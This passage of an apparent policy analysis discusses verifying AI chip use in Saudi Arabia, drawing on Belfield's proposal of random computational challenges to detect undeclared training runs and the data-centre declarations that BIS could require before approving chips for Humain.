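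Belfield suggests catching unreported runs by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is too busy to answer in time may be working on something undeclared. This would work well for chips that are supposed to be idle. In a busy commercial data centre, most chips would have an innocent reason for being slow, and inspectors would have to compare their activity with the operator's logs.

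Even then, the condition would not cover a model trained elsewhere and downloaded by a Saudi company, so it would limit the training of dangerous models in the kingdom much more than their use.

Saudi Arabia would want something in return, and the obvious offer is access to chips without a quota or a separate negotiation each time. It would also ask whether American developers were accepting the same inspections. Belfield accepts that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their access to chips, and that critics may say the system unfairly divides countries that are allowed a dangerous capability from those that are not. The nuclear suppliers got most buyers to accept unequal duties, but they had decades to do it and the support of a widely ratified treaty.

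The declaration and the count need neither a treaty nor new technology. Humain wants many more chips than it is currently allowed, and before approving them BIS could ask the Saudi government for a list of every large AI data centre in the kingdom.
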